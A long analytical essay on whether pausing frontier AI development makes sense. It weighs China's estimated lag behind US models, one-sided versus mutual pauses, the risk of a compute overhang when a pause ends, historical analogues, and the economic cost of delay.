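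A lead of a few months is decisive only if AI improves so fast, or gives its owner so much power, that whoever comes second never catches up. Mistakes would also be hardest to correct in that situation, so both the race and the time for safety work matter more. This is awkward for Cowen, because by 2026 he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. If the world changes that slowly, losing six months would hardly decide who leads it.

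In a comment under Stein-Perlman's copy of the letter, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who signed it, objected to the whole idea of racing. He wrote that Americans had built the atomic bomb because they feared Germany would get there first, and the hydrogen bomb because they feared the Soviet Union would, but that neither rival had been anywhere close. He thought they were now telling themselves the same story about China. He also thought the United States, with 4% of the world's people, was imposing the risk on everyone else without their consent.

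Miller is right about Germany, which never came close to building a bomb, though the Allies could not be sure of that until late in the war, but he is wrong about the Soviet Union. The United States tested its first full-scale thermonuclear device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a weapon that got part of its energy from fusion, and it tested a true hydrogen bomb in 1955. The two cases are a good reason to measure how far behind a rival is instead of assuming it. Miller's point about consent holds however far behind China is, but it is a reason to ask other countries, including China, for their consent, and not specifically a reason to pause.

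### How long a pause the lead allows

Alexander's surgical pause, in which the leading laboratories stop just before AI becomes dangerous, would last slightly less time than the West's lead over China. If the West were about to create dangerous AI and China were two years behind, he writes in *Pause For Thought*, the right length would be "1.9999 years". That would give alignment researchers as much time as possible while still letting the West build it first.

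The four decimal places are a joke, since nobody can measure a lead to within an hour. Alexander says that supporters of a surgical pause would be very conservative about its timing and its length. In practice the rule is something like

T < A − m

where T is the length of the pause, A is America's lead, and m is a margin for errors in measuring the lead and for the work still to do after the restart. If the lead is 24 months and the margin is 8, the pause can last at most 16 months.

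The rule assumes that China would keep its usual pace during an American pause. If China has been moving quickly by copying, it will slow down once there is nothing new to copy, which would allow a longer pause. At half speed, it would need four years to close a two-year gap. In 2023 Alexander thought China had so far only copied American advances, and that nobody knew whether it could do cutting-edge research itself. Theft of unpublished methods, however, would shorten the permitted pause.

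America can also use its lead only once, so if it uses up 1.9999 years before the first dangerous system, it will have almost none left for the second. In an email that Alexander printed, Stein-Perlman warned that the American government might see China catching up and end the pause early, which would be especially bad if the safety plan relied on the pause lasting until the dangerous period was over. He worried about China catching up mainly because having few leading laboratories, on friendly terms with each other, would make it easier to avoid a race near the end. Chinese values had little to do with this worry.

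### How far behind is China?

Two estimates from around 2026 put the gap at a few months, but neither directly measures China's distance from the American frontier.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. It grouped the models by how companies release them, not by country. People often read the gap as China's lag because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only as an online service, and OpenAI has released an open-weight model.

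The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. The estimate covers only two models and one kind of skill. A laboratory that concentrates on coding could be close behind in hacking and much further behind in scientific reasoning.

Epoch AI has also compared American and Chinese models directly, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison lists models only up to December 2025, but the scores Epoch published for its open-weight comparison allow a rough update. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's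 Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, which puts Kimi about five months behind.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones depend partly on the method. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that laboratories release models in steps, so an American model seldom has exactly the same score as the Chinese one. Counting from the American model just above makes the gap look too short, and counting from one just below makes it look too long. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and counting from there puts Kimi more than eight months behind instead of five. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Three days after Kimi came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly eight points higher than Kimi. At 14 points a year, that difference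 equals between six and seven months.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict all this. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes its finding that the gap in performance "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives the same figure. But 2.7% is a difference in score, which does not show how long China would take to close it. On Epoch's index, 2.7% of the leading score would be about four points, or between three and four months of progress. Stanford also reports that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025, but no Chinese model has ever led Epoch's index. Epoch's combined index is probably the better guide for applying Alexander's rule, because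 it covers many skills and converts more easily into time.

Alexander gave a longer estimate in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He wrote that America had about ten times as much computing power as China, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. Chinese companies may do better than that comparison suggests because, as he says, advances made in one country quickly spread to the other or get stolen.

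The table shows how much of each gap would remain after a six-month pause if China kept its usual pace and America made no progress.

| Comparison | Gap | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and best closed models, 2026 | 4 months on average | Open-weight models 2 months ahead |
| Two Chinese models and the frontier, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | Between 2 months ahead and 1 month behind |
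| Best Chinese models and the American frontier, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | China 1 month behind on average |
| Total computing power, late 2025 | 1 to 2 years | China 6 to 18 months behind |

On Epoch's direct comparison, a one-sided pause of six months would use up nearly all of the average seven-month lead. The Institute's answer to Cowen was fair in 2023, but relying on it in 2026 would be unwise. Anthropic's six-week delay uses about a fifth of the same lead. These figures cover only released models, so the real lead could be longer if American laboratories have much better unreleased models, or shorter if Chinese laboratories do.

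Alexander mainly argued in the 2025 post that people who worry about China should worry much more about chips. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, for the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued, and about twice as much if America sold China its advanced chips directly. He was defending laws that require testing and disclosure, which he thought would add 1–2% to the cost of training and reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold.

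If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a twofold one is worth about four to seven months. Falling from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would therefore shorten the lead by eight to 17 months, which is longer than a six-month pause. This calculation applies Alexander's conversion loosely, because the projections cover one year's new chips and not each country's whole stock. Still, someone who opposes a pause because of China should oppose those chip sales at least as strongly. Alexander complained that many loud critics of safety rules did the opposite, and named David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, as an example.

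### One-sided and mutual pauses

The arguments so far assume that America pauses and China does not. Alexander grew impatient with that assumption, and in 2026 he wrote *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. A supporter of a pause keeps proposing an agreement that both countries could enforce. An opponent, whose microphone is cut off at the end, keeps answering that a unilateral pause would give China control of the world.

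The supporter argues that China might agree to a pause. Chinese and American scientists have had some fairly successful talks, Xi Jinping has expressed some concern about the risks, and China has more reason than America to want a pause because it is behind. The two countries could monitor each other's data centres, which Alexander thinks would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been. They could agree in advance on a red line that starts the pause and green lines that end it. People could keep using existing models throughout. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, and says he would be glad to debate that.

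Alexander quotes three advocates to show that they want a mutual pause. The campaign group PauseAI mainly asks for a treaty that China also signs. Yudkowsky wants major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, in large enough numbers that no country falls behind by agreeing. David Krueger, who spoke at a round of protests, wants the companies to agree first, then America and China, then everyone else, with each promise conditional on the others. Alexander says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause, and challenges his critics to name someone who does.

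They could name him as a supporter of a one-sided pause, at least a mild one. In *Pause For Thought* he was willing to consider a strong pause if other countries joined, and otherwise "a weaker one calculated not to put us behind hostile countries". The length-of-lead rule exists to keep the weaker pause safe. The weaker pause is very different from what his opponent in the dialogue attacks, but it means China's progress matters to supporters too.

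Some Astral Codex Ten readers called the post a strawman. Others replied that it matched what prominent opponents actually say, and that the supporter's lines include serious objections as well as his answers. One reader asked what happens if America asks for a mutual pause and China refuses. America would then have to continue or stop alone, and the reader suspected that people who think AI will kill everyone would choose to stop. The suspicion is fair about anyone who thinks a Chinese AI would be as deadly as an American one, because that person loses little if China catches up. Supporters would be more convincing if they said in advance how they would respond to a refusal.

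The readers' best objection was that China could use a pause to catch up in chipmaking. China might sign today because it is behind in chips and in the machinery for making them, but it could keep building factories and researching chipmaking unless the agreement also stopped both. If it started cheating some years later, America might catch it quickly and still find that a ten-year lead in chips had shrunk to two years or to nothing. Another reader answered that America could keep building factories too, and would probably find more paying uses for the chips.

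How serious this is depends on the length of the pause. According to Alexander, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production and is working on that with or without a pause. A six-month pause would last a twentieth of that time, but in a ten-year pause America would give up the chance to use its advantage while it had one. A treaty could limit chip factories too, but it would then have to cover an industry that also makes parts for phones, cars and weapons.

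Other readers thought that both governments would cheat. Each might want a secret AI programme more than it wanted to stop the other's, so their negotiators would deliberately write weak monitoring rules. The public would see a treaty to pause, but each government would cheat, assume that the other was cheating too, and speed up. One reader put the chance of the American military accepting Chinese inspectors at close to zero.

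This objection is harder to answer than the claim that China will cheat, because better inspection technology doesn't help if neither side wants to use it. One reply was that even a bad treaty would slow AI down, because developers would lose the profits and the testing by millions of users. But alignment researchers would then have only the last public models to study, while the dangerous ones were secret, so safety work might slow down more than AI did. Rival powers have agreed to inspections before. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases for years, though China has never accepted a comparable arrangement with the United States.

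Even if both countries keep their word, they may want different things from the agreement. AlesZiegler argues in *AlesZiegler's Quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, that China might accept a ceiling on capabilities that is the same for both countries, but would be far less likely to accept one that keeps it in second place. Chinese leaders have watched their country go from far behind in almost everything around 1990 to the frontier in many fields, and they have little reason to settle for less in AI. But under an equal ceiling, the leading country stops at once while the other keeps advancing until it catches up. With a gap of seven months, the American lead in released models could be gone within the first year of a pause that both obeyed. America would probably lose most of its lead in a mutual pause, and supporters should admit this. They can still argue that a lead matters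 much less when neither country is moving towards anything dangerous.

A commenter under Stein-Perlman's post, JWS, thought China had the same reason as anyone else to slow down, since an AI system that nobody controls would end any Chinese century. This argument holds only if Chinese leaders believe such a system is possible. In a 2025 post, Alexander describes them as mostly not believing in superintelligence and planning to win by putting slightly weaker AI into factories, robots and drones. If he is right, they are not racing towards what the rationalists fear most, but they also have less reason to sign a treaty against it.

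### Talks between the two governments

Cowen's claim that no international cooperation was available was also a forecast, and it has held up only in part. In November 2023 China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement at a British summit that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement put limits on training AI systems.

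The two governments went further in September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi. On the 25th, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its statement the next day, China used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

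Two governments can warn each other about accidents without either slowing AI development. But Cowen had written as if there was nothing to discuss and nobody to discuss it with. Alexander had argued in 2023 that "China will never agree" is a poor reason not to start negotiating, because America can refuse to sign if too few countries join. He made an exception for negotiations that built up so much political momentum that America signed a treaty rigged against it.

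## What happens when a pause ends

Even if every laboratory agreed to a pause, nobody cheated, and China joined, the pause would still have to end one day. Barnett warned that AI might then become much more capable almost overnight, because laboratories would resume training with everything they had accumulated during the pause. People in the debate call this unused potential an overhang.

### How an overhang builds up

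A compute overhang consists of the chips and money that build up while large training runs are banned. Laboratories normally train larger models each year, partly because chips improve and partly because companies buy more of them. During a ban, engineers keep designing better chips and companies keep building data centres to serve their customers. When the ban ends, a laboratory can use all of this for a single run far larger than its last one, skipping the sizes in between.

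An algorithmic overhang is a buildup of better methods during a pause, when researchers can still test many new ideas on small models. Once large training runs resume, a lab can apply all at once the improvements it would otherwise have introduced over several models.

A ban on large runs may push researchers towards better methods, as the LessWrong commenter who refused to sign the letter feared. It would also free the chips a laboratory had set aside for its next big run, so researchers could use them for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the speed of algorithmic progress as depending on how hard new ideas are to find and how much compute researchers spend on experiments. On those assumptions, moving chips from training to experiments would speed up algorithmic progress, and only a limit on all of a laboratory's compute would slow it. But the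 model ignores labour, and the extra chips will help less if good researchers are scarcer than chips.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts how many innovations in a catalogue of past ones would still have been possible under various limits on compute. It concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The limits that might slow it are 10 to 100 times lower than the compute developers used to train frontier models in 2025, and they would apply to everything a laboratory does with its chips. The pause letter would have limited only the training of the most powerful models.

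Whether the new methods pile up or come into use straight away depends on what kind they are. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. In the extreme case, a better method adds nothing until a laboratory has enough compute to use it. Models would then stop improving during a long pause, and the unused methods would make the jump at the end bigger. But researchers who expected a long shortage of compute might look for methods that suit small runs, as academics already do. Those methods would improve models during the pause and make the jump at the end smaller.

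### Why a jump might be worse than steady progress

Alexander argues in *Pause For Thought* that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in fairly simple systems. He sees a danger in a sudden jump, after which they would face a system much more powerful than anything they had seen.

Belrose made this a large part of her case against pausing. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can use well-tested models from the previous generation to help check the new one. After a large jump, the old models may be too weak to help. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from failed alignment came from sudden jumps, and she noted that pessimists such as Yudkowsky also fear that people will have to succeed at the first attempt. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, from AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace co-founded, adds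 that the public would have less time to get used to each level of capability.

A hypothetical laboratory plans to release models A, B and C a year apart, but a two-year pause begins after A. If the laboratory recovers all the missed progress as soon as the pause ends, C arrives on its original date, and safety researchers have had two years with A and no time with B. If it recovers none, B arrives a year after the pause ends and every later model is two years late, so researchers gain two extra years with A and lose nothing. The case against a pause on these grounds therefore depends on how much of the missed progress the laboratory recovers at once.

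Whether a pause helps also depends on how useful extra time with an old model is. Belrose thought that researchers confined to models like GPT-4 would drift into speculation they could not test, as she believed they had before large language models existed. That fear is reasonable for a pause of many years, but researchers were unlikely to run out of things to learn about GPT-4 in six months, because it was only two weeks old when the letter appeared.

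### A simple model

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose it normally grows by a factor G each year, and a pause lasts T years. Let c be the share of the missed growth that laboratories recover at once, counted in years of progress. The size of the jump is

J = G^(cT)

and AI remains (1 − c)T years behind its old schedule. If c is 1, laboratories return to the old trend immediately and the pause has caused no lasting delay. If c is 0, there is no jump and the whole pause becomes delay.

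Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* uses a growth rate of five times a year for training compute. For algorithmic efficiency, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about three times a year, at which a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Together these give G = 15. With full recovery, a six-month pause ends in a jump of

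15^0.5 ≈ 3.9 times

For comparison, an outside estimate puts GPT-4's training compute at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 60 to 70 times that of GPT-3. Methods also improved in the roughly two and a half years between the two models. At a threefold improvement per year, this adds a factor of about 16, so effective compute grew about a thousandfold in total.

This growth is multiplicative, so the fair way to compare jumps is by their logarithms. On that scale, a jump of 3.9 times is about a fifth of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A five-year pause with full recovery gives a jump of 15⁵, or about 760,000 times, which is nearly twice the GPT-3 to GPT-4 step, with no models in between.

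These figures are only an illustration. They assume that laboratories recover everything at once, and nobody knows how much more dangerous a given increase in effective compute makes a model. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also very uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports a range of three to 60 times a year. The table holds training compute growth at five times a year and varies the rest.

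| Algorithmic progress a year | G | Six months, c = 1 | Five years, c = 1 | Five years, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 | 3.9 times | 760,000 times | 15 times |
| 10 times | 50 | 7.1 times | 310 million times | 50 times |
| 60 times | 300 | 17 times | 2.4 trillion times | 300 times |

The largest numbers in the table are mostly a reason not to extend such a rate for five years. The table makes the disagreement look more important than it is, because the jump equals cT years of ordinary progress whatever G is. If methods had been improving 60-fold a year since 2020, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was much bigger too, and six months of progress would still be about a fifth of it. The estimate matters more if progress has sped up. If methods improved threefold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and improve 60-fold a year now, the six-month jump would be about two-fifths of that step.

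Part of the uncertainty comes from what people measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability from the rise in capability for a fixed amount of compute, but it lacked the data to test whether progress differs between small and large training runs. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the example of an innovation that cuts the cost of a tiny model by 50% and the cost of a huge one by 90%. It also warns that progress may be faster at making existing capabilities cheaper than at reaching new ones. The danger of an overhang comes from new capabilities, so the highest estimates may exaggerate the jump.

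The size of the jump also depends on how a government defines the limit. The Future of Life Institute's measure was training compute, and under such a limit laboratories could use better methods on permitted models throughout the pause. If those methods work in smaller runs, their benefits arrive gradually, and only the growth in compute arrives all at once when the pause ends. That reduces the six-month jump from 3.9 times to 2.2 times, and the five-year jump from 760,000 times to about 3,100 times.

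### What would make the jump smaller

The recovered share, c, probably falls as the pause gets longer, because a laboratory can find a few thousand extra chips much more easily than a few million. After six months of growth in training compute, a 90-day run would need about 14,000 H100 chips, compared with 6,400 for GPT-4, and a large company could probably have found those in 2023. After five years of growth, it would need 20 million chips, costing about $600 billion at 2023 prices. Belrose expected chip performance per dollar to double every two and a half years, which would reduce the cost to about $150 billion, still an enormous amount for one training run.

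So the size of a long-run overhang depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips when they cannot train larger models on them. AI Impacts doubts they would buy as many, since AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. But under the pause letter, companies could keep selling their existing models, which takes a lot of chips. When the pause ended, they could move some of those chips to training. Epoch AI thinks laboratories can keep increasing their training compute this way for another year or two, even if their total stock of chips grows more slowly.

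To go beyond that reserve, a laboratory has to build data centres. This takes a long time, and Epoch AI expects the delays to add up as the centres get larger. Investors are also reluctant to pay for a huge expansion all at once because they are unsure of the returns, and a long ban would probably make them more cautious.

Larger models need more data as well. If developers increase the size of a model and its training text in equal proportion, the text grows with the square root of compute. Six months of compute growth requires about 1.5 times as much text, and five years requires about 56 times as much. Developers could collect or generate some of this text during the pause, but perhaps not 56 times as much of the same quality.

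Developers also learn from each training run. Stein-Perlman points out in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he says he does not know how much better.

A government could also end the pause gradually. Stein-Perlman suggested a ceiling that rises over time, or safety tests for each large training run. If the ceiling let effective compute advance by two years' worth of usual progress each year, models would return to the old trend after a period as long as the pause. Belrose replied that even this would be faster than progress without a pause, and she doubted that politicians would manage a careful schedule. They could choose a slower schedule and accept a permanent delay, but they would have to enforce limits for years after the pause officially ended. Manheim agreed that lifting every limit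 at once would make a sudden jump more likely, but he objected that nobody was proposing to do that.

Limits on compute also leave algorithmic research unrestricted. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests a way to address this during a temporary pause. Companies might be required to spend all their compute on running existing models, leaving none for experiments. Few new methods would then accumulate, but the companies' stock of chips would keep growing.

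### Where the bloggers fit

Barnett and Belrose both warned of a large jump, cT, and expected it to grow with the length of the pause, though Barnett's main concern in his September essay was an indefinite ban. But Belrose's hardware figures make short pauses look harmless. If hardware improves twofold every two and a half years, it improves by about 15% in six months and fourfold in five years. Her larger figures, 16-fold and 256-fold, are for pauses of ten and 20 years. A critic who argues that a six-month pause would cause a big jump also has to count growth in spending and better methods, and even then the jump in the model is only a fifth of a GPT generation.

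Zvi thought overhang was a reasonable objection to a long pause, but that six months was too short for it to matter. He also expected a delayed GPT-5 to be "(almost?) six months of progress more powerful" and jokingly called it GPT-5.2, which happens to match the estimate of a fifth of a generation. In the model's terms, he put c close to 1 and relied on T being small, so the two views are consistent. They imply that the pause would hardly have delayed dangerous AI, which he accepted because he wanted the pause as practice in coordination.

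Alexander saw compute overhang as a drawback of a simple pause, which he said "simply replaces gradual progress with sudden progress". This assumes that progress fully catches up once the pause ends. If companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run, as most people in the debate thought, the pause would also have interrupted little training and created little overhang. The objection that a simple pause would be useless therefore weakens the objection that it would cause a jump.

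Cowen's objection that temporary measures become permanent also conflicts with the overhang objection, because a ban that never ends produces no jump at its end. AI Impacts quotes the same Washington saying as Cowen to explain why overhangs are rare. A critic can still fear both outcomes, since a ban might last for decades and then collapse, as Alexander expected a total stop to do. But a pause of T years has only T years of progress to divide between delay and jump, so the critic cannot count all T years as both.

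### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in several hundred graphs of technological progress. An overhang would appear as steady growth, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then rapid growth back towards the old trend, driven by an input that had kept improving during the pause. The graphs came from a collection of 135 data sets on cost and production and another of 21 case studies of sudden progress.

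The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. AI Impacts adds that few people put serious money into the record. If it had mattered more, somebody might have fitted a jet engine earlier, and there might have been no jump.

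Optical cables are a better example, since progress paused and then returned fully to trend. But that pause had a technical cause, because the next generation of cables needed three changes to work together. For Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, AI Impacts found no usable figures on production costs. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

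Nobody expects looser rules to let nuclear power make up all the progress it has missed. American plants were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter rules could cut construction costs by a factor of ten. Full recovery would put costs where the old trend would have taken them by now, making plants a million times cheaper.

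AI Impacts concludes that overhang is possible, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. Besides the fall in demand for chips, it suggests that bans rarely end completely. For example, rules on recombinant DNA stayed stricter after the moratorium than before it. A ban also drives away investors and skilled workers, and the workers are slower to return. These are good reasons to expect a small c after a pause of many years, but much weaker reasons to expect one after six months, because few engineers would change careers over a pause that short.

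The search is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of those technologies went through a pause that outsiders imposed and later lifted. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI might depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. The land speed record supports this objection, because it was the only case in which a crucial input clearly improved while the technology did not, and a burst of progress followed.

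In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a LessWrong version of the same discussion, readers considered the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. Treaties limited battleship building until the end of 1936. The American navy then showed something like a catch-up, but those of the other great powers did not, and the author thought that a navy's size depended mostly on the international situation. This makes the navies a poor precedent for a technical overhang, but they may still be relevant to AI, because much of the growth in training compute comes from decisions to spend more, and a government that feared a rival could raise its spending very quickly once a treaty lapsed.

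### Models of a pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months whether or not it trains. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so extra chips help less than in the simple model.

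If this laboratory pauses for 12 months at the start, it at first progresses twice as fast as it would have at the same stage without a pause, and it is still about 35% faster by the end. Gan's equations imply that it finishes a little over five months late, having recovered nearly seven of the 12 months over about 11 months of work. This gradual catch-up is more believable than a jump on a single day, though safety researchers would still have less time with each new model.

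In a scenario where the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%, Gan finds that the early pause lowers it by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety while waiting. The risk falls because the laboratory waits with a fairly harmless model and then spends less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory is then waiting with a dangerous model. But Gan assumes that the risk of each advance depends on how much capability increases, not on how quickly. Gan acknowledges that this leaves out the danger of rapid advances, which Barnett and Belrose feared. The numbers also come from the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than measurements.

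A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), covers a pause that two countries agree on. One country is six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so after two years it could catch up in 5.74 months if it secretly resumed. The overhang therefore matters before the pause officially ends, because whichever country breaks the agreement first can use it. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the agreement for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, China and the United States would pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than either. Gan thinks cheaper monitoring and shared safety research might extend an agreement, but does not show that they would extend it to five years.

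Stopping algorithmic research as well would not necessarily help. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* separates unused investment, unused hardware improvements and unused software improvements. It finds that if powerful AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency could greatly increase the top speed of later progress. Developers would have many easy software improvements left to make and a large stock of hardware on which to run more AI systems to find them. The result depends on AI systems being able to do this research, which was speculative in 2023 and is much less so in 2026. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a more recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, still lists as an open question whether chips that pile up during a slowdown would create a dangerous overhang.

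### The year after GPT-4

For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no rival released a model that was clearly better. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, was among the first that were arguably better, but it and the other leading models of that spring were only modestly ahead of GPT-4. Progress later sped up, probably in large part because laboratories learned to train models to reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

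Nobody paused in 2023. Google was training Gemini for part of the year, other companies were catching up with OpenAI, and OpenAI itself released an improved GPT-4 in November. The best released models barely got better while the work behind them continued, so this was closer to the pause in optical cables than to a ban. People could still cite the period on either side of the argument about overhangs, using the modest improvements of early 2024 to doubt that they exist or the faster progress that followed to warn about them.

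A real test needs a laboratory that could start a larger run but doesn't. Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of 2026 comes closer to that. But if G is 15 and recovery is full, six weeks would produce a jump of only about 1.4 times, which outsiders could not distinguish from the ordinary difference between one model and the next.

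## What six months of delay would cost

A pause has an opportunity cost if laboratories cannot make up all the lost progress afterward, because the benefits of AI then arrive later. Cowen spent only a few lines on this in his March 2023 essay, where he expected "immense benefits" from making intelligence more freely available and thought AI could help with other existential risks. He didn't name those risks or estimate how much a few months would matter. His case was against stopping in general, and the loss from a six-month pause may be small even if the loss from a permanent ban would be enormous.

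### Growth, jobs and the models already on sale

Under Cowen's 2026 forecast, AI would raise annual economic growth from 2% to 2.5%. If the extra growth starts six months late, the economy is about 0.25% smaller at every later date than it would have been, and it reaches any given size about five weeks late. In the United States, that is roughly $75 billion a year. People who expect AI to raise growth more will estimate a higher cost. If AI raised growth to 10% a year, the same delay would leave the economy 4% smaller.

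Early measurements are much closer to Cowen's forecast than to 10%. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official pay records. They reported in 2025 that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 occupations exposed to AI. They could rule out effects larger than 1%. Later that year, researchers writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis used American workers' own estimates of time saved to calculate that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, or a little over 0.2% every six months.

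Workers may misjudge how much time AI saves them, though. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. After trying to repeat the trial with newer tools, METR reported in February 2026 that programmers were probably now working faster with AI, but it could not measure the gain reliably because many of them refused to do some tasks without it. Models have improved a great deal since most of these measurements, so the measurements are a better guide to what people stood to lose in 2023 than to what they would lose now.

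The pause would not have affected most of those early gains. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a long "AI summer", in which people would enjoy the benefits of existing systems and society would have time to adapt. Zvi also expected companies to keep developing uses for GPT-4. The signatories had not asked anyone to shut down GPT-4, but a reader of Aaronson's *If AI scaling is to be shut down* objected that it made him ten times more productive, and that shutting it down would sacrifice a certain benefit to avoid a possible harm.

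New technology also spreads slowly. Companies took decades to reorganise their factories around electricity, and many businesses had barely begun to use GPT-4 when the letter appeared. Companies still learning to use one model would lose little by waiting six months for the next.

The reply that GPT-4 would stay on sale during a pause is good for the first year or two and weaker after that. If every later model arrives six months late, so does the one that helps cure a common cancer, and having GPT-4 does not help the patients who die in those six months. If a pause would forgo large benefits, most of them are distant ones like this.

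Ozimek objected to pausing in order to protect jobs, and Zvi agreed. In the standard economic argument, a machine that does a job more cheaply leaves a country with more to share, and the government can use part of the gain to help the workers who lose out. Blocking the machine saves their wages but gives up the gain. The pause would also have protected very few jobs, since employers could have gone on replacing people with GPT-4.

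A better argument for slowing down on workers' behalf is that people cope with change more easily when it is gradual. Alexis Hunt, another of Aaronson's readers, thought governments might reasonably spread out a disruption if they planned to lift the restrictions eventually. Hunt would have chosen 18 months, long enough for officials to write rules but too short for them to lose focus. Ozimek's objection succeeds against one of the letter's stated reasons, but it does not affect the argument about extinction, because a government could not compensate for that loss.

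### The break-even condition

Aaronson asked the signatories when they would know that the risks of pausing exceeded the risks of continuing. He could imagine GPT-5 leading to everyone's death, but he could just as easily imagine it saving the world from "various natural stupidities". If both outcomes are possible, a pause would delay the potential benefits as well as the potential harm.

The earlier rule of thumb for small probabilities, that waiting must lower the risk from AI by more than the chance of another disaster in the meantime, can be made exact. Let p be the chance that AI ruins humanity when it arrives, and h the chance that something else does so during the delay. Suppose the pause lowers p by x. If laboratories go straight ahead, humanity comes through with probability 1 − p. If they pause, humanity has to survive the delay and then a smaller risk from AI, so the probability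 is (1 − h)(1 − p + x). The pause improves the odds when

x > (1 − p)h / (1 − h)

The factor 1 − p appears because ruin during the delay costs less if AI was going to ruin humanity anyway.

In *Pause For Thought* (October 2023), Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, down from 33% in March. But he expected a future without AI to be "short and grim". He thought people would most likely kill themselves with synthetic biology. If they didn't, he expected stagnation, spreading authoritarian and mob rule, and falling birth rates to impoverish the world. He put the chance at more than 50% that humanity would be "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century.

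If the danger is the same every year and adds up to 50% over a century, the chance of ruin in any six months is

h = 1 − 0.5^(0.5/100) ≈ 0.35%

If the risk from AI (p) is 20%, the pause is worthwhile only if it reduces that risk by more than about 0.28 percentage points (x), to about 19.7%.

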